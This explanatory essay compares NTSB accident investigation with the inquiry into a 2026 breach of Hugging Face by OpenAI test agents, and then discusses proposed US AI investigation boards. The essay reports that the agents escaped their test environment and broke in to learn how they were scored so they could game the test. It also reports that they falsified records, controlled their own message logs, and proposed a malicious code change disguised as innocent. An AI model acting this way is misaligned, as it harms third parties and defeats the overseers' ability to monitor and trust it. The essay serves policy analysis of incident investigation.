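Software specialists used the car's data to work out what the system had registered. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which left plenty of time to brake. But the system kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her movement history with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The company had also built in a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for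 false alarms, and only 0.2 seconds remained when the delay ended.

The human performance specialists looked at the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. People who watch over a machine that almost always works tend to stop watching, a well-known effect called automation complacency. Replacing a distracted operator therefore doesn't prevent the next one from losing attention in the same way.

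Investigators then asked what Uber had done about that risk. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its supervisors seldom checked the video of operators at work. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Arizona let companies test such cars without showing the state how they would do it safely, and the NTSB recommended that the state start asking companies for this information.

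The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors found no basis for criminally charging Uber and charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A team of programmers could have explained the software, which was the new link in this causal chain. They could have explained much less about boredom, supervision or state law, which the NTSB had been studying for decades in pilots, train drivers and their employers.

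### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, but it had evidence only from its own systems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its announcement of 16 July, in which the company said it still did not know which language model the attacker had used. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July and connected it to the breach on 20 July. Until then, each company had part of the evidence, but neither knew that the two parts were related.

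Four sets of investigators then covered different parts of the chain:

| Investigator | What it examined | Who set the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | What the intruder did and reached in its systems | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Events on its own side from May onwards, including its response | OpenAI |
| CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers | OpenAI's key findings, and ways to prevent a repeat | OpenAI, which engaged them |
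| METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation | An agreement with OpenAI, which chose the dates |

Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Scientific American. It had no evidence of changes to its public models, but was still checking whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data. When its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI tools, the tools' safety filters blocked the requests because the data looked malicious, Bitdefender reports. METR and Redwood had similar trouble until OpenAI switched the filters off for them. An investigator of AI incidents may therefore need an AI company's permission to use its tools for the analysis.

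*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by a team from METR and Redwood, was the only published account by outsiders who had seen OpenAI's internal records. The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run new experiments on the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

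OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' recorded reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to the test, and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. News reports had described the breach as an attempt to steal the answers. A security firm could trace every step of the break-in and miss this motive, which matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would have left the agents with the same reason to attack.

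### What no outsider examined

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. The team did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs.

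The most serious gap is probably in how people responded to the warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed agents with forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the same series of tests but advised that there was no need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats this as one of several missed chances, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

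A human performance group at the NTSB would ask what the staff on call that day understood, how often such alarms turned out to be false, and whether the staff had the authority to halt an expensive test. Investigators in Tempe got some of their most useful findings from equivalent questions, but nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for asking them about this incident. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind.

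Nobody had the job of examining government oversight either. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

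Prosecutors and politicians have stronger powers than METR but different aims. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to keep its documents. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. These inquiries can obtain documents that a voluntary investigator would never see. But an engineer who expects to be a witness has good reason to say as little as possible, which is why the NTSB keeps lawyers off its teams.

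### Was it independent enough?

One reader of the METR and Redwood report commented on the forum LessWrong, objecting that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral third party to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and a law to compel companies that refused to grant it.

The report itself contains the best evidence for this view. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. NTSB investigators don't face it in the same form, because the agency doesn't need to be invited to investigate the next crash.

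OpenAI also gave its own account of the breach at a security conference on 5 August, the day the team began its second visit. The NTSB doesn't let parties to its investigations do this. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash for releasing information early, although Tesla said it had already decided to leave.

In OpenAI's defence, it had no legal duty to give anyone access, and it gave the team more when the team asked. The original plan was two days with about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. By the third visit, the team had about 1,300 records and had checked that they covered the great majority of the relevant activity. The team used the extra access to correct mistakes. For example, it first took a recurring word in the agents' messages for a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that the word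 was an agent's name.

The team also published quickly, on 26 August, about six weeks after the breach, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. AI companies replace their models so quickly that a report published after 20 months might describe a system that nobody uses anymore.

These were good terms for a company to offer voluntarily, but they would make a poor general rule. A company with more to hide could offer only two days, or nothing. Readers would have no way to tell whether the company had narrowed the scope to save time or to avoid an embarrassing question.

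### What GovAI recommends

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, argues that the public learned of recent incidents mainly because companies, victims, government evaluators or independent researchers chose to speak, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
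3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these would have helped in July. If Hugging Face could have traced the agents to their developer, it wouldn't have had to wait for OpenAI to discover its own connection to the attack. A duty to report near misses might have alerted someone outside the company to the June alarm, provided that OpenAI's staff had recognised it as a near miss. They did not think it serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have reported it.

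The safe harbour is the hardest recommendation to get right. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. In aviation, federal law partly addresses this by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages while letting lawyers use its factual reports. Something similar could work for AI, though a company shouldn't be able to protect a damaging document just by attaching it to an incident report.

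The US government has since adopted parts of this approach as voluntary guidance. In October three agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that these cover cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is harmed. They also cover near misses. The agencies leave the investigation to the company, and ask it to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes. The White House was designing a separate process for companies to report incidents to federal officials.

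### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a body to review cyberattacks, modelled loosely on the NTSB. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and private companies. The board could not issue subpoenas. Its members had other full-time jobs, and some had to step aside from particular cases because they worked for companies that competed with those under review or sold to the same customers.

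Even so, the Cyber Safety Review Board did some valuable work. In 2024 it reported on how hackers linked to China had accessed US officials' email through Microsoft's systems. It found that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, much as the NTSB had concluded about Uber. Cybersecurity specialists can evidently reach findings about management if their mandate allows it. Microsoft cooperated, but the board had no power to compel it to.

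The order required the board to review the SolarWinds attack on government agencies and companies first, but it never did. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was reviewing a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. No law gave the members fixed terms that would have protected them, and the review stopped.

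An act of Congress would make a successor more secure, though the president could still interfere with it. In May 2025, the president removed the NTSB's vice-chair before his term was over. But the NTSB had its own staff, budget and legal duties, and its investigations continued.

### The proposed boards

*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, the proposal that most resembles the NTSB. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) directs an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to determine which abilities make a model dangerous and to develop best practices for companies, but the board's duties don't include investigating incidents.

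| | NTSB | Markey's board | Warner's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Investigate transport accidents | Investigate cyberattacks by AI agents | Develop evaluations and best practices |
| Members | Five, with no more than three from one party | Five, with no more than three from one party | At least one chosen by each of five federal officials, plus outside experts |
| Expertise | At least three members with relevant qualifications or knowledge | Technical staff, including engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts | AI specialists from inside and outside the industry, people who design tests of AI, and others the Secretary of Commerce finds useful |
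| Subpoenas | Yes | Yes | None among the powers listed for the board |
| Near misses | Investigates some serious ones | Yes | Voluntary reports go to NIST |

Markey's board would work separately from regulators and would not assign fault or legal liability. The Senate would confirm its five members, who would serve five-year terms. This design would address the main weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board, although waiting for Senate confirmation could leave seats empty for long periods.

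However, the board's remit may be too narrow. It would review attacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face might not count as either. The board might be able to examine such a case through its power to study weaknesses in the AI supply chain, since many companies use models that Hugging Face hosts. Congress could avoid this question by defining a serious incident by what the AI did, as the October guidance does, rather than by whom it affected.

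Warner's bill defines an AI safety incident more broadly, as any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment. This would include many near misses. But the incident database relies on voluntary reports, and companies are least likely to report incidents that embarrass them. The bill would also let employees of AI companies sit on the risk board, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. That is sensible for writing standards, because they know what is practical. For an investigation, it would be better to follow the NTSB and have them help establish the facts but not decide the cause.

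A third proposal, a bill with support from both parties, would create one board to review cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it in November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, along with proposed safeguards for federal AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. A combined board makes sense for cases like Hugging Face, where the same event was a security breach for one company and an AI failure for the other. The main danger is that the new board would depend on cooperation, as the earlier board did.

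The sponsors have little time, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats take over the majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). In December, House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies and push for new rules. Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). The parties do have some common ground. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, and the caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together after incidents, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). These briefings would be much less than an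 investigation, but they could help lawmakers see what an investigation would need.

### How far the comparison with transport goes

The NTSB learns a great deal from repetition. Airliners of the same type fly for decades, so finding a fault in one may save passengers on hundreds of others. AI incidents are now common enough to compare, since Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Hoefer describes a quite different case, in which an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after the practice version failed to load. AI models change within months, but some of the failures around them, such as poorly isolated test environments and alarms that staff dismiss, may recur for years.

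An investigation can't start until someone notices the incident. People notice a plane crash at once, but an AI incident can go unnoticed for months. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia in July, and the company didn't detect it until late September. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said that the company told his government on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox.

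The agents' records in the Hugging Face case included their reasoning at each step, which makes them more informative than the wreckage of an aircraft, but also less trustworthy, because the agents tried to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the records they examined contained at least one false entry. As far as the team could tell, these entries were all small and obvious tests. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' messages, the agents had also gained control of the system that stored them. The team thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages much, but couldn't rule it out.

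The team also had far too much to read. Many records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the team had to give most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model's analysis was well over a thousand pages long and contained errors that the team took some time to catch. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The team found no sign that the model had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

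A future investigator could reduce this risk by using models from other companies and having people read a random sample in full. Both would take time, and the second would also take more people who can interpret such records, of whom there are few. Digital forensics is an established profession, but the study of why AI agents misbehave is not. The small organisation that helped investigate this breach also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, whereas the NTSB can staff an engine group because thousands of people have spent their careers on engines.

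Independent access is the easiest part of the transport model to copy, because it depends on law rather than the state of the science. Congress could give a board the right to enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff, with penalties for destroying evidence. Congress could also decide what stays secret. Federal law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio, as Ars Technica's *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices* (2026) explains, though the agency usually publishes its factual reports and evidence. That rule is the same for every airline, and no airline applies it to its own crash, whereas OpenAI decided what to redact when it was the company under investigation.

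Publication can be risky, even under a clear rule. In May 2026 people used AI tools to reconstruct pilots' voices from published images of a crashed cargo plane's cockpit audio. One of them needed about ten minutes, according to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). The NTSB closed its whole public archive while it checked what else it had exposed. A full account of an AI break-in could do more harm, because it might help someone repeat the break-in. An AI board would need both a public record and a sealed one that qualified outsiders could examine.

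### Links outside computing

The specialists that Johnson lists for Markey's board all work with computers. They could establish how an agent got out and what it accessed. They would be much less help in explaining the 27 June decision to let the test continue, or why a warning to a national government ended up in a general inbox. Those questions need people who study how organisations handle alarms, as the NTSB's human performance specialists do. The list isn't exhaustive, so the board could hire them, but if it starts with malware analysts, it may come to see every incident as a malware problem.

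Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If that is right, investigations also need people who understand how models are trained. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for succeeding by unintended methods. A forensic analyst who starts from the day of the break-in would have no particular reason to examine training that happened months earlier.

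Understanding the consequences may require expertise even further from computing. If the agents had entered a hospital's systems instead of Hugging Face's, someone would have to find out whether patients missed treatment and whether staff could work from paper records. A doctor or hospital manager would know which delays were dangerous. The board can't employ a specialist in every field, but it could arrange in advance to borrow them from other agencies. It could then send one to any incident that affects their field and decide afterward whether it needs them. The NTSB would be an obvious source of human performance specialists and of people who have run investigations involving a dozen fields.
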